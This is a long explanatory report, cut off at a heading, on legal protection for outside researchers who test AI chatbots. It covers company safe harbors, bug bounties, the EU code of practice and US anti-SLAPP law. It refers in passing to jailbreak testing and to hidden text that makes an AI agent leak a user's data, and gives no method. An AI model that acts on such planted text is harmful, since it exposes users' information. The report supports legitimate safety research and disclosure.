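Security researchers have often received legal threats from the companies whose flaws they found. Many companies now publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which explains what outsiders may test, how to report a flaw and how long to wait before making it public. These companies usually promise not to sue anyone who follows the policy. HackerOne introduced a standard version of the promise in 2022.

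Social media researchers had no equivalent. In January 2022 Alex Abdo and four co-authors proposed "a safe harbor for platform research", which would legally protect researchers and journalists. As Longpre and colleagues describe the proposal, protection depended on people's conduct rather than their identity. A researcher who was sued would have to show in court that they had followed the rules.

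Longpre and 22 co-authors applied the idea to generative AI in a March 2024 paper. They argued that chatbots are even harder for outsiders to study than social media, because testers need an account and cannot see the answers other people get. On the Knight First Amendment Institute's website, eight of them announced an open letter making the same demands. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed it, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a memo to Congress by Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024).

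### Seven companies' policies in early 2024

The paper compared the policies of seven companies. All seven banned some uses of their models, but they differed in what they promised testers and in how they treated users whose accounts they restricted.

| Company | Legal protection for testers | Gave reasons for enforcement | Allowed appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and some model safety research | No | Yes |
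| Anthropic | Security research, at its sole discretion | No | No |
| Google | Unclear | To some extent | No |
| Meta | Security and privacy research, at its sole discretion | No | No |
| Cohere | Permission for stress tests, but no promise not to sue | No | No |
| Inflection | None | To some extent | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |

Google's entry is unclear because the paper's main text includes the company among those with a safe harbor, while its appendix lists none.

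Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its models through its API. Testers had to immediately report any output that broke Cohere's rules, and could use that output only to document the results "in a responsible manner". If a report embarrassed Cohere, the company could have argued that the documentation was not responsible.

Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public interest research, and said Midjourney suspended the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. Researchers could not always replace an account easily, because a company could also block their credit card and email address.

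### What the companies would promise

Longpre and colleagues drafted model wording for companies to adopt. The legal part starts with a general promise not to "threaten or bring any legal action" against anyone who does good-faith research and follows the company's disclosure policy. Under the more specific promises that follow, the company would:

- treat the research as authorised under the CFAA and similar state laws;
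- make no section 1201 claim over bypassed technical measures;
- waive any terms of service or usage rules that would forbid the research, but only for that research;
- take steps to make the researcher's good faith known if someone else sues.

The promise not to threaten legal action is valuable to a small nonprofit because its legal costs start when it receives a demand letter. The protection would also cover testing for any behaviour that the company's usage policy forbids, not just security flaws, so a tester could use jailbreak prompts to look for hate speech or dangerous instructions.

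In the technical part, the company promises "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and agrees to reinstate any it wrongly suspends. It also agrees not to restrict research because it goes against the company's interests. The company would then not be able to suspend someone over an unflattering test by citing a clause like Anthropic's ban on use that causes "reputational harms".

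The company still has to tell researchers apart from people who want the harmful answers. One of the paper's solutions is to let universities and nonprofits decide who gets access. Each organisation would have its own API keys, approve its own researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data.

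The other solution combines registration with appeals. Before testing, researchers would file a form listing their names, affiliation, timetable and the forbidden topics they plan to study. If the company's systems flag a researcher's account, staff would check whether the activity matches the form. A researcher who is still suspended could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get an answer within a fixed period, such as 30 days.

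Registration has drawbacks for a critic. The company would first check whether the account belongs to a recognised academic or research institution. The hypothetical three-person nonprofit might fail that check, as might an independent artist like Reid Southen, who co-wrote the paper. Registering also tells the developer in advance what the nonprofit will test. The developer could quietly tighten the filters on that account, so the nonprofit would want to repeat some prompts from an ordinary account, if its registration allows that.

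### The researcher's duties and the 90-day delay

In return, researchers must test only the systems the policy covers, avoid disrupting them and stay away from other people's data. They must report a flaw promptly and keep its details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If a flaw exposes someone's private data, they must stop testing, report it immediately and delete every copy. Deleting the data can conflict with the duty to preserve evidence, which arises once a lawsuit looks likely, so a tester facing both duties should call a lawyer first.

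The delay comes from software security, where it gives a company time to repair a flaw before attackers learn about it. It makes less sense for the nonprofit's 39% failure rate than for the jailbreak prompts behind it, because only the prompts could be misused. Since the duty applies to "vulnerability details", the nonprofit could argue that it may publish the failure rate immediately and the prompts later.

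Publishing the number without the evidence carries its own legal risk, because a report that shows its evidence is much easier to defend against a defamation claim. Waiting 90 days and publishing both is probably safer, unless people are at risk in the meantime. By then the developer may have replaced the model and could call the findings out of date. The nonprofit can respond by naming the version it tested and, if it can afford to, running the same prompts on the new one.

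### Who decides what counts as good faith

In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition of a legal safe harbor was removing that power. Otherwise, a company angry about a report could declare that its author had acted in bad faith and withdraw the protection.

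A court might not accept such a declaration. Many states require a company to use its discretion under a contract honestly, and a judge could ask whether the company had a real reason for the declaration. But the researcher would have to pay a lawyer to make that argument.

If the policy does not let the company decide what counts as good faith, a court can decide by looking at what the researcher did. Evidence of good faith could include an early report to the company, a written test plan and proof that the researcher stopped when private data appeared. HackerOne recommends that the two sides first try to agree, then turn to established best practice if they can't. It also says a company should not remove protection retroactively. The outcome is still uncertain, but the researcher can at least prepare by keeping evidence of good faith.

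### Whether it would stop a suit over the report

The specific promises in the model text remove the main claims over access, but they do not mention defamation, trade libel or any other claim over publication. An evaluator sued over a report would therefore have to rely on the general promise.

| Claim | Specific promise | Likely result if the researcher followed the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of terms of service | Yes | The claim should fail |
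| CFAA | Yes | The claim should fail because the company authorised the access |
| Section 1201 | Yes | The claim should fail |
| Breach of confidentiality | No | A separate signed agreement would probably still apply |
| Defamation or trade libel | No | Depends on how a court reads "any legal action" |
| False advertising | No | The same question, with a weaker position for a firm selling its own product |
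| Interference | No | The same question |

The evaluator has a reasonable argument from the wording, because a defamation suit is a legal action and the promise protects "anyone conducting good faith research" without limiting the type of claim. In their announcement on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website, the authors wrote that the commitments should protect research "even when it exposes a company to criticism". The promise would do little to protect critics if a company could sue them as soon as they published.

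The developer would reply that the general promise must have some limit, since testing a chatbot in good faith surely does not give a researcher the right to invent a story about the developer's chief executive. It could argue that the specific promises define that limit, because they cover only claims about access. The paper's discussion of lawsuits also focuses on the CFAA and section 1201. A judge could reasonably conclude that the developer gave up its claims over the testing but not over false statements.

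Both readings are plausible, though the developer's reading may be slightly stronger for accusations that go beyond the test results. The count of 78 harmful answers is a research finding, so the hypothetical nonprofit could fairly call it part of the research. But the tests did not show that the developer "misled the public", so a court could let the developer sue over that accusation even if it treated the rest of the report as protected.

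The nonprofit could also lose its protection against the access claims by publishing too early. If it posts all 200 prompts on the day it finishes and tells the developer afterwards, it breaks the disclosure rules, and the developer can argue that its waiver of the terms of service no longer applies. The nonprofit could then face a contract claim over the jailbreak prompts as well as a defamation claim over the report.

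A developer could protect publication by adding one sentence to its safe harbor, such as "We will not sue over a report of this research unless its author knew that a statement in it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was." A prominent developer would give up little, since it would probably have to prove knowledge or recklessness in a defamation case anyway. A little-known developer would give up more, since it might otherwise have to prove only carelessness.

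### Objections to safe harbors

A company might worry that people caught misusing its model will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what someone did. A person who asked for malware and used it would gain nothing from claiming to be a researcher. The company would still spend time investigating false claims, but many would be easy to reject if researchers registered before testing.

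In their memo to Congress, Klyman and colleagues wrote that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks", because foreign adversaries will look for the same flaws anyway. That claim is too strong, since many people who could not find a jailbreak themselves could copy a published one, which is a good reason to delay disclosure. The earlier paper was more cautious and acknowledged that the trade-offs needed more empirical study.

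Vetting applicants also costs money, and by 2024 AI companies already had backlogs of requests for research access. Having universities do the vetting would reduce the cost for the companies, but a company could choose a few friendly partners and exclude its harshest critics. The paper suggested letting the National AI Research Resource, a US government pilot that gives researchers computing power and other tools, help choose the partners.

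Evaluators doubt whether they could enforce a voluntary promise. A US court could treat a published policy as an offer that the researcher accepted by following it. Even without a contract, a company would find it hard to call access unauthorised after publicly authorising it. But companies can change their policies, so a researcher should save the version in force on the day of the test. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) keeps the old terms for flaws that a researcher disclosed before a change. The old terms might not cover a researcher who tested before the change but reported afterwards.

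A developer's promise does not bind anyone else. A copyright owner could still sue over images an evaluator published, and an online store could object to an agent the evaluator sent there. The developer would only help make the researcher's good faith known. The model text does not commit the company to paying a researcher's legal bills, although the paper's abstract describes the proposal as "indemnifying" research, which normally means covering someone's losses.

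A developer also cannot stop a prosecution, such as one over child abuse images that a test produced. Longpre and colleagues wanted governments to issue guidance on testing for illegal output. They thought firm protection from criminal charges might require legislation, though a statement like the Justice Department's policy on security research could help.

Companies' lawyers have been another obstacle. According to the memo to Congress, some companies liked the idea of a safe harbor, but several said they would not change their policies until the government required them to. A lawyer who approves a safe harbor may later have to explain a case of misuse, so it is personally safer to advise against one.

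### HackerOne's AI safe harbor

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne announced a standard safe harbor for AI research, which AI developers that use HackerOne can adopt instead of drafting their own. According to HackerOne (2026), a company that adopts it treats good-faith AI research as authorised, exempts that research from some terms of service and supports the researcher if a third party sues. HackerOne says it aligned the wording with several recommendations, including the memo to Congress and *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper that calls for better ways for outsiders to disclose flaws in general-purpose AI.

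The statement covers tests for a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", so someone testing for bias would have a much clearer claim to protection under it than under the Justice Department's policy on security research. Demanding payment for findings or copying the system to build a competing product may count as bad faith.

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* offers less protection for a published report than the 2024 model text. Under the statement, a developer promises not to bring legal action "for Good Faith AI Research", which is defined as accessing or using an AI system for testing. The developer could argue that its defamation suit is over the publication rather than the testing. The evaluator could answer that the definition also considers how researchers use what they learn, but that argument is weaker than the one available under the 2024 wording,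 where the promise covers "any legal action" against the researcher.

The evaluator also has to report the research to the company while the programme is active. Someone who tests a chatbot and takes the results straight to a newspaper might therefore not qualify. The statement does not require evaluators to wait 90 days before publishing, but a company's own programme rules may restrict publication.

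HackerOne turns on its older security safe harbor by default for new programmes, but a company's administrator must opt in to the AI version by selecting "Yes". A badge on the programme's page shows that the company has adopted it. Adoption does not add any systems to the programme's scope, so a tester should check for both the badge and the model's inclusion in the list of covered systems.

HackerOne's announcement named no adopters of the AI safe harbor, though it did name Anthropic as a customer. CyberScoop asked OpenAI and Anthropic for comment on the launch, but neither had replied before publication.

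### Anthropic's policies

Anthropic pays people who report flaws through its public bug bounty on HackerOne. The record of the policy it published there on May 7, 2026 does not show the AI safe harbor as enabled. The policy puts jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations out of scope and gives an email address for reporting them. Anthropic's legal promise covers efforts to find and disclose vulnerabilities "in accordance with this Policy", so a person who sends a jailbreak to that address cannot assume the promise applies to them.

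Anthropic still decides alone whether someone acted in good faith, although it says it will generally presume so if they follow the rules. It asks researchers not to tell anyone about a flaw until it gives them written permission. It says it fully supports the right to publish and presents the request as a matter of timing. But the policy sets no deadline for granting permission, so a researcher who hears nothing must either wait indefinitely or risk losing protection.

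Anthropic closed an earlier HackerOne programme on the same day. Anthropic (2026) lists it as having HackerOne's security safe harbor, but the programme's rules excluded adversarial testing of models and left the question of good faith to Anthropic's "sole determination". Under HackerOne's guidance, a company should not decide that question alone. An evaluator who relied on the safe harbor label without reading the rules would have misjudged their protection.

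Anthropic has also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks. After the 2024 paper appeared, it started a model safety bounty for new, "universal" jailbreaks that could expose dangerous weaknesses in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) counted this as an exception to the industry's focus on security. The bounty helps people looking for severe flaws more than it helps the nonprofit, which measured how often ordinary safeguards fail.

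### OpenAI's policies

OpenAI made the clearest early change. In late January 2024, after reading a draft of Longpre and colleagues' paper, it extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues considered this the closest to a full legal safe harbor among the seven companies, but found its scope ambiguous. A university laboratory would presumably qualify as academic, but a nonprofit using the same methods might not.

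A year later, Klyman and colleagues described OpenAI's safe harbor as covering "academic research related to model safety" in limited cases. In June 2026, the company's disclosure page contained no safe harbor wording. Instead, OpenAI refers researchers to the rules of its bug bounty on Bugcrowd, a platform similar to HackerOne. An evaluator should read those rules on the day of the test to check whether they still include the 2024 extension, and ask OpenAI in writing if this is unclear.

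SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the bounty's original rules required researchers to keep a flaw confidential until OpenAI authorised its release, which the company aimed to do within 90 days. This target is weaker than a promise that researchers may publish after 90 days, because the company can miss it.

On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a second bounty for safety problems that are not security flaws. It covers, for example, hidden text that makes an AI agent leak a user's information, if the attack works at least half the time. The company considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and it can take specific steps to fix them. Jailbreaks are out of scope. According to SecurityWeek, the new programme follows the older one's rules, with several additions.

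OpenAI invites selected people to attempt jailbreaks in private programmes. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. A non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, answer and finding. There are good reasons to keep a working biological jailbreak secret, but participants who found that the safeguards failed badly would have needed OpenAI's permission to publish even the failure rate.

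### xAI, Google, Meta and Cohere

xAI's notice for people reporting flaws, valid until June 2026, directed security researchers to a HackerOne programme and anyone with a jailbreak to its safety team's email address. xAI did not promise in the notice itself to refrain from suing, but it limited what a researcher with a claim against the company could recover to $200.

According to Klyman and colleagues, Google and Meta offered bug bounties and legal protection for security research as of February 2025, though Meta still reserved the sole right to decide whether research was done in good faith. Cohere still allowed testers to attack its models if they disclosed the results properly, but it did not explicitly promise them legal protection. Testers should check for later versions of all three policies.

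A developer with no suitable policy can still give permission. The nonprofit could write to the developer before testing, describe the planned prompts and ask for an exemption from the terms. It should also ask the developer to confirm in writing that it will not sue over an honest report of the results. A lawyer should review the letter before it is sent, because a refusal would leave the nonprofit worse off than if it had never asked: the developer could later show that the nonprofit knew it lacked permission.

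### Proposals to Congress

Unlike a company's promise, a law could bind prosecutors and third parties, and it could also apply to companies that refuse to adopt a policy. In their June 2024 memo, Klyman and colleagues asked Congress to add AI to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill whose Section 9 would have created a safe harbor for research on social media. They thought the section probably excluded services such as OpenAI's API.

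They also wanted to expand a bug bounty at the Defense Department. Congress had told the department in its defence bill for 2024 to set up a bounty for AI models that it was integrating into its operations. That bounty covered only security flaws, so they drafted an amendment to add "unsafe model behaviors". The department would then have paid people for finding some safety problems, but the amendment would not have protected someone testing a commercial chatbot on their own initiative.

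By February 2025 the authors were saying that policymakers should require safe harbors if companies did not adopt them voluntarily. A statute that copied the 2024 model text would still leave judges to decide whether it covered defamation. Congress would need to mention publication explicitly, and would probably have to allow suits over deliberate lies.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU has come closer to protecting publication. Developers can voluntarily sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, released in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the safety and security chapter, signatories that develop the most advanced models agree to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access. They also agree not to retaliate against those evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the models or publishing their findings.

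The evaluators must meet conditions similar to those in the 2024 proposal. They may not deliberately disrupt the model, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, but the developer may not use it to delay publication for more than 30 business days unless the case is exceptional. This limit is roughly six weeks, about half of the usual 90 days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

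The main problem for the hypothetical nonprofit is that the no-retaliation promise appears in a passage about evaluators who receive this special access. Developers choose them under published criteria, so the promise may not cover someone with an ordinary account. A developer could also argue that suing over a false accusation is not retaliation. And since the code is addressed to regulators, an evaluator might have to complain to the EU's AI Office rather than enforce it directly. An evaluator who receives access should ask the developer to repeat the promise in their contract.

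### Audit laws and voluntary commitments in the US

In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but these commitments did not include protection from lawsuits. A company could meet them by paying for reports of security flaws while still banning jailbreak tests in its terms of service. More than a year later, Klyman and colleagues described the results as uneven.

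The audit laws and company commitments of 2026 may create more work for outside evaluators, but a duty to hire an auditor does not by itself stop a developer from suing a tester it did not hire. The hired auditor will probably sign a contract with confidentiality terms. Before relying on an audit law, an evaluator should check whether it expressly bans retaliation and whether that ban covers uninvited testers and published findings.

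## Anti-SLAPP statutes in the United States

A strategic lawsuit against public participation (SLAPP) is a weak suit that punishes public speech through the cost and stress of defending it. An anti-SLAPP statute lets the defendant seek early dismissal and often recover legal fees. An evaluator can use one without the developer's consent, and the statutes cover claims over a published report, which most safe harbors don't cover. Forty states and the District of Columbia have an anti-SLAPP statute, but many federal courts refuse to apply them, so an evaluator's protection depends heavily on where the developer sues.

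### A California motion, step by step

California's statute is one of the strongest, and several leading AI developers have their headquarters in the state. Under *Section 425.16* of the California Code of Civil Procedure (2024), a defendant has 60 days after receiving the complaint to file a "special motion to strike." The court should hold a hearing within 30 days of the motion, unless its calendar is too full.

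The defendant first has to show that the claim arises from protected activity. The statute lists four kinds:

- statements made in an official proceeding, such as a legislative hearing;
- statements about an issue that an official body is considering;
- statements in a public forum about an issue of public interest;
- any other conduct that furthers free speech on a public issue, which lawyers call the catchall.

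If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff must show "a probability" of winning. This is easier than it sounds, because the judge accepts the plaintiff's evidence and asks whether it could support a verdict, without deciding whose evidence is better. Keating and colleagues describe the test as often amounting to a plausible initial case. It is still harder to meet than the standard for an ordinary motion to dismiss, because the plaintiff must present evidence rather than rely on the allegations in the complaint.

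Discovery stops when the defendant files the motion, although the judge can allow specific requests for good cause. A defendant who wins the motion is entitled to legal fees, while a plaintiff who defeats it gets fees only if it was frivolous or meant solely to cause delay. In state court, either side can appeal the ruling immediately, and an appeal from a denial normally keeps the case on hold.

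A defendant who loses at first can win on immediate appeal. In September 2026, a California appeals court reversed a trial judge and threw out the television producer Dan Schneider's libel suit over the documentary series *Quiet on Set*, according to Law360's *'Quiet On Set' Makers Beat Producer's Libel Fight On Appeal*. Schneider had sued in May 2024, so even this early dismissal took more than two years. *Victory! California Appeals Court Refuses to Revive Surveillance Tech CEO's Meritless Lawsuit* (Noble, 2026) reports that a journalist's win over a surveillance-technology executive survived an appeal the same month.

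### The invented nonprofit's motion

Suppose the hypothetical nonprofit and the developer are both in California, and the developer sues for defamation in state court. The nonprofit's lawyer files the anti-SLAPP motion with the report, the log of 200 prompts and answers, and sworn statements from the three staff members about how they graded the answers. The first step should be easy because the nonprofit posted its report on a public website, and whether a widely used chatbot gives harmful answers is plainly an issue of public interest.

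The developer then has to support its claim with evidence. It might submit a statement from an expert who regraded the answers and found 60 harmful ones instead of 78. That would not help much, because a 30% failure rate is still far worse than the advertised 5%, and the failing grade is an opinion.

The developer has a better chance with the accusation that it "misled the public". It could submit internal tests from before the advertising campaign in which the safeguards did block 95% of similar requests. The judge would probably accept this as enough evidence that the accusation was false. A prominent developer would also need evidence of actual malice, which is hard to get while discovery is paused. The developer could ask the judge for the nonprofit's staff messages about that one sentence, a request more likely to be granted than a demand for all of the nonprofit's email.

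In *Baral v. Schnitt* (2016), the Supreme Court of California held that a judge can strike the parts of a claim that rest on protected activity and lack enough evidence, and leave the rest. The judge could therefore remove the count and the grade from the case and let the developer continue suing over the words "misled the public". The nonprofit would recover some of its legal fees but would still have to defend the rest of the lawsuit.

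If the nonprofit won the motion completely and its lawyers had spent 100 hours on it at $450 an hour, it could ask for $45,000 in fees. It would usually have to pay the lawyers in the meantime, unless they agreed to wait. Keating and colleagues point out that the prospect of an award encourages lawyers to take clients who cannot pay.

### Sharper Image v. Consumers Union

*Consumer Reports* tested the Ionic Breeze, a silent air purifier sold by the retailer Sharper Image, for its February 2002 and October 2003 issues. One article called the machine "quiet but ineffective" (quoted in Parloff, 2004). The reviews threatened a product line that had made up 16% of Sharper Image's sales in 2001.

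Sharper Image sued the magazine's nonprofit publisher, Consumers Union, for product disparagement in federal court in San Francisco in September 2003. It blamed the reviews on bad testing, arguing in part that measuring how quickly a machine cleans the air was unfair to a slow device meant to run all day. Developers make much the same objection when they say that a benchmark does not reflect how people use a model.

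Consumers Union filed its motion to strike the following month (Consumers Union, *CU Files Motion To Strike Sharper Image Lawsuit Under California Anti-SLAPP Statute*). In November 2004, Judge Maxine Chesney granted it, finding "no reasonable probability" that Sharper Image could prove its case. The company preferred a different test, but that did not prove that the published results were wrong. Because Sharper Image had not produced enough evidence that the reviews were false, she did not need to decide whether Consumers Union had acted with actual malice (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Libel suit over Sharper Image product review dismissed*, 2004).

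Sharper Image appealed, then withdrew the appeal and paid Consumers Union $525,000 for legal fees and other costs. Boehland writes in *Sharper Image Drops Lawsuit Against Consumers Union* that the suit also revealed that Sharper Image was paying a researcher $6,000 a month for studies that supported sales of the purifier.

Consumers Union had a much harder time with Suzuki, which sued over a 1988 report that its Samurai vehicle tipped over too easily. In 2002 a federal appeals court let Suzuki take the case to a jury, partly because there was evidence that the testers had changed the driving course after the vehicle repeatedly stayed upright. In a 2004 settlement, Consumers Union published a clarification but paid no damages. An evaluator who rewrites the prompts after a chatbot passes should therefore report the first round too. Otherwise the developer may have evidence like Suzuki's, which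 Sharper Image lacked.

The Sharper Image ruling is still a good guide to how a judge may treat a dispute over test methods, but it is less reliable on procedure because federal courts in California now give defendants fewer of the statute's benefits.

### Evaluators with paying clients

The Ionic Breeze reviews were available to anyone who bought the magazine. An evaluator that sells private ratings may not get the same protection. DoubleVerify labelled FilmOn's video sites as "Adult Content" and copyright infringement in confidential reports to advertisers, and it won its anti-SLAPP motion in two lower courts. The appeals court compared the labels to film ratings and thought it did not matter that only clients saw them.

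In *FilmOn.com Inc. v. DoubleVerify Inc.* (2019), the Supreme Court of California unanimously reversed. It held that a judge applying the catchall provision must consider who was speaking, to whom and why, and whether the statement contributed to public discussion. DoubleVerify's reports were tables of web addresses, traffic figures and categories. Clients used them only to decide where to advertise and had agreed to keep them confidential.

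Under the decision, a company that charges for its work can still be protected in some cases. The court discussed an earlier case about a consultant whose client competed with a waste hauler. The consultant's report used public records to show that the hauler had overstated how much waste it recycled, and a local sanitation board changed its contracts and policies as a result. The appeals court had protected the report because it added to a public debate about landfill and recycling.

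Section 425.17(c) removes anti-SLAPP protection from some sellers' statements, even those on an important public issue. It applies when a business makes factual claims about its own or a competitor's products, either to win sales or while delivering what it sells, to customers or people likely to influence them. This exemption did not apply to DoubleVerify because the company did not compete with FilmOn. A separate rule protects journalists and people writing for academic journals from the exemption.

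| Evaluator's statement | Likely treatment in California |
|---|---|
| A nonprofit posts a chatbot's failing grade online | Covered, as a public statement on an issue of public interest |
| A firm sends confidential grades to hospitals that subscribe | Probably not covered, as in *FilmOn* |
| A paid consultant writes a public report for a city choosing a chatbot | Probably covered, as with the recycling report |
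| A company tells buyers that a rival's safety filter fails more often than its own | Excluded by section 425.17(c) |

A developer and a company that sells safety filters may disagree about whether they are competitors. The filter company could say that its product supplements the developer's chatbot. The developer could reply that the chatbot already has filters, and that customers choose between those and the company's.

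A firm that sells private ratings the statute does not cover can still defend the lawsuit by arguing that the ratings are accurate, but it loses the pause in discovery and the right to recover legal fees. It can improve its position by publishing the grades and method when it sends clients the detailed version, because the statute should cover the public report even if it does not cover the private one.

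### Contract and computer-access claims

A developer may try to avoid the statute by suing over the testing instead of the report. Judges consider which act the plaintiff says was wrongful, not what the claim is called. If the developer sues the nonprofit for using jailbreak prompts, it can argue that the alleged wrong, entering the prompts, is not speech.

The nonprofit would answer that the testing was a step towards publishing the report, which makes it "conduct in furtherance" of free speech under the catchall. California courts have accepted similar arguments about news gathering. The court in *FilmOn* cited a case in which an appeals court protected a news organisation's contracts because they shaped how it gathered and reported the news. The federal judge in X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate also applied the statute to a contract claim over scraping. The nonprofit's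 argument is stronger if the developer wants compensation for customers who left after reading the report than if it wants only the cost of investigating the account.

Passing the first step may not be enough, since the developer can often use the nonprofit's own log to prove a breach of contract, though the developer would still need evidence of recoverable damages. A signed confidentiality agreement is more dangerous. In *Navellier v. Sletten* (2002), the Supreme Court of California said that a person who has validly agreed not to speak has in effect given up the statute's protection if they later break that agreement.

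The statute also does not protect speech or conduct that is clearly criminal. In *Flatley v. Mauro* (2006), a lawyer threatened to publicise a rape allegation against the dancer Michael Flatley unless he paid a large settlement. The Supreme Court of California held that the demand was extortion as a matter of law, so the lawyer could not use the anti-SLAPP statute when Flatley sued. This exception applies only if the defendant admits the illegality or the evidence proves it conclusively. A developer could hardly meet that standard over ordinary jailbreak prompts, since the courts have not settled whether they violate computer-misuse law. It might meet the standard against a tester who admits opening other customers' conversations.

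Federal courts do not apply state anti-SLAPP statutes to federal claims, so a developer that sues under the CFAA, section 1201 or the Lanham Act can continue with that claim even if the judge strikes its state-law claims. Including a federal claim also allows the developer to sue in federal court.

### State laws in late 2026

Keating and colleagues counted 38 states with a working statute in August 2025, plus the District of Columbia. Michigan's first anti-SLAPP law took effect on March 24, 2026, and South Dakota's on July 1, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' guides to *Michigan* and *South Dakota*. That brought the total to 40. The ten states without one are Alabama, Alaska, Mississippi, New Hampshire, North Carolina, North Dakota, South Carolina, West Virginia, Wisconsin and Wyoming.

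The statutes vary a lot in the protection they give. New Mexico's covers only speech addressed to a government body. Virginia's gives immunity for statements on matters of public concern but provides no special procedure for raising that immunity early in a case. Keating and colleagues graded 25 of the 39 statutes in the A range and six in the D range. An evaluator in a state with a weak statute could pay for most of a lawsuit before getting any benefit from the statute.

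Many states are replacing weak anti-SLAPP laws with the Uniform Public Expression Protection Act, a model statute that the Uniform Law Commission adopted in 2020. In July 2026, Missouri became the seventeenth state to enact a version (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Recent changes in state anti-SLAPP laws*). Its previous law covered only speech and conduct at public hearings (News/Media Alliance, *Missouri Strengthens Anti-SLAPP Protections, Adopts UPEPA Model*).

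The uniform act protects speech on any matter of public concern and generally stops the whole case, not only discovery, while the judge considers the motion. The plaintiff must then present evidence for every essential element of the claim. The act's wording follows ordinary standards for dismissal and summary judgment because Washington's highest court struck down that state's previous statute in 2015 for letting judges decide disputed facts that belonged to a jury.

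The model act gives evaluators that sell goods or services less protection than California's statute does. It does not cover claims against a business over communications related to its own sales, even if the statement is not about the business or a competitor. A testing firm that puts a critical report on the same page as its price list should check its state's version of the act.

Texas narrowed its anti-SLAPP law in 2019. A defendant must now show that the suit is "based on" or "in response to" protected speech, not merely related to it. Texas also exempted some trade-secret suits that arise from employment or contractor relationships, which could affect an evaluator working for a developer under contract.

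Congress has never passed an anti-SLAPP law. Senator Ron Wyden and Representatives Jamie Raskin and Kevin Kiley introduced a bipartisan bill in December 2024, but it expired when that Congress ended the next month. A federal statute could cover claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Lanham Act, and would end the disagreement among federal courts over whether state anti-SLAPP laws apply in federal court.

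### When a case is in federal court

A federal court that hears a state-law claim, such as defamation, applies the state's substantive law but follows federal procedure. Anti-SLAPP statutes are hard to classify as substantive or procedural because they protect a right to speak by changing the procedure. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether federal courts should apply them.

| Appeals court | Main state or district | Position |
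|---|---|---|
| First Circuit | Massachusetts | Applied Maine's statute in 2010 |
| Second Circuit | New York | Refused to apply California's in 2020 |
| Fifth Circuit | Texas | Refused to apply Texas's in 2019 |
| Ninth Circuit | California | Still applies parts of California's |
| Tenth Circuit | Colorado | Refused to apply New Mexico's in 2018 |
| Eleventh Circuit | Florida | Refused to apply Georgia's in 2018 |
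| D.C. Circuit | District of Columbia | Refused to apply the District's in 2015 |

In *Klocke v. Watson*, a father sued a former classmate of his late son for defamation. The Fifth Circuit held that Texas's statute could not apply in federal court because it demanded more from the plaintiff at the start of a case than the federal rules do. The Second Circuit reasoned similarly about California's statute in *La Liberte v. Reid*, a suit against the television host Joy Reid over social media posts. Under the federal rules, a case survives a motion to dismiss if the complaint is plausible, and it survives summary judgment if there is a genuine dispute over the facts. California's statute would have stopped some cases that passed both tests.

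Some trial judges consider the fee provision separately from the rest of the statute. Media Law Resource Center (2025) describes a New York case in which the judge treated that state's fee provision as substantive and applied it. A state's adoption of the uniform act does not guarantee that defendants can use it in federal court. In June 2025, a federal judge in Pennsylvania refused to let Donald Trump use Pennsylvania's version against a defamation suit.

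The Ninth Circuit applies California's statute but has narrowed it. Since 2018, it has required that plaintiffs get a chance at discovery before a court rules on a defendant's motion that disputes the facts. This helps explain why Reveal spent nearly two years in discovery even though it won under an anti-SLAPP law.

The Ninth Circuit weakened the statute again in October 2025. In *Gopher Media LLC v. Melone*, eleven judges unanimously held that a defendant who loses an anti-SLAPP motion in federal court can no longer appeal immediately. An evaluator might therefore have to go through discovery and a trial before an appeals court could reverse a wrongly denied motion.

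The judges assumed, without deciding, that the statute applies in federal court. Four of them wanted to hold that it does not, and argued that the right to fees is "all that really remains" of the statute in federal court (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Ninth Circuit Takes Sting Out of California Anti-SLAPP Law Again*). The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) declined to review the case on June 15, which left the question open.

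Another Supreme Court decision has made the statute's future in federal court less certain. In *Berk v. Choy*, decided on January 20, 2026, a patient had sued for medical malpractice in Delaware, where the plaintiff must file a medical expert's statement supporting the claim. The Court held that this requirement does not apply in federal court because Rule 8 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already specifies what a complaint must contain and does not require evidence.

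*How Berk v. Choy validates 25 years of Ninth Circuit dissents* (Ehrlich, 2026) argues that the same reasoning reaches California's anti-SLAPP statute, which also makes plaintiffs show evidence near the start of a case. Chance and Cuff also expect trouble for such laws in *Supreme Court Ruling Signals Trouble Ahead for Anti-SLAPP Statutes in Federal Court* (2026). Defendants can still point out that *Berk* was not about speech or who pays legal fees. The fee rule probably has the best chance of surviving, but an evaluator should not count on the statutes' other protections in a new federal case.

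### How a developer might get into federal court

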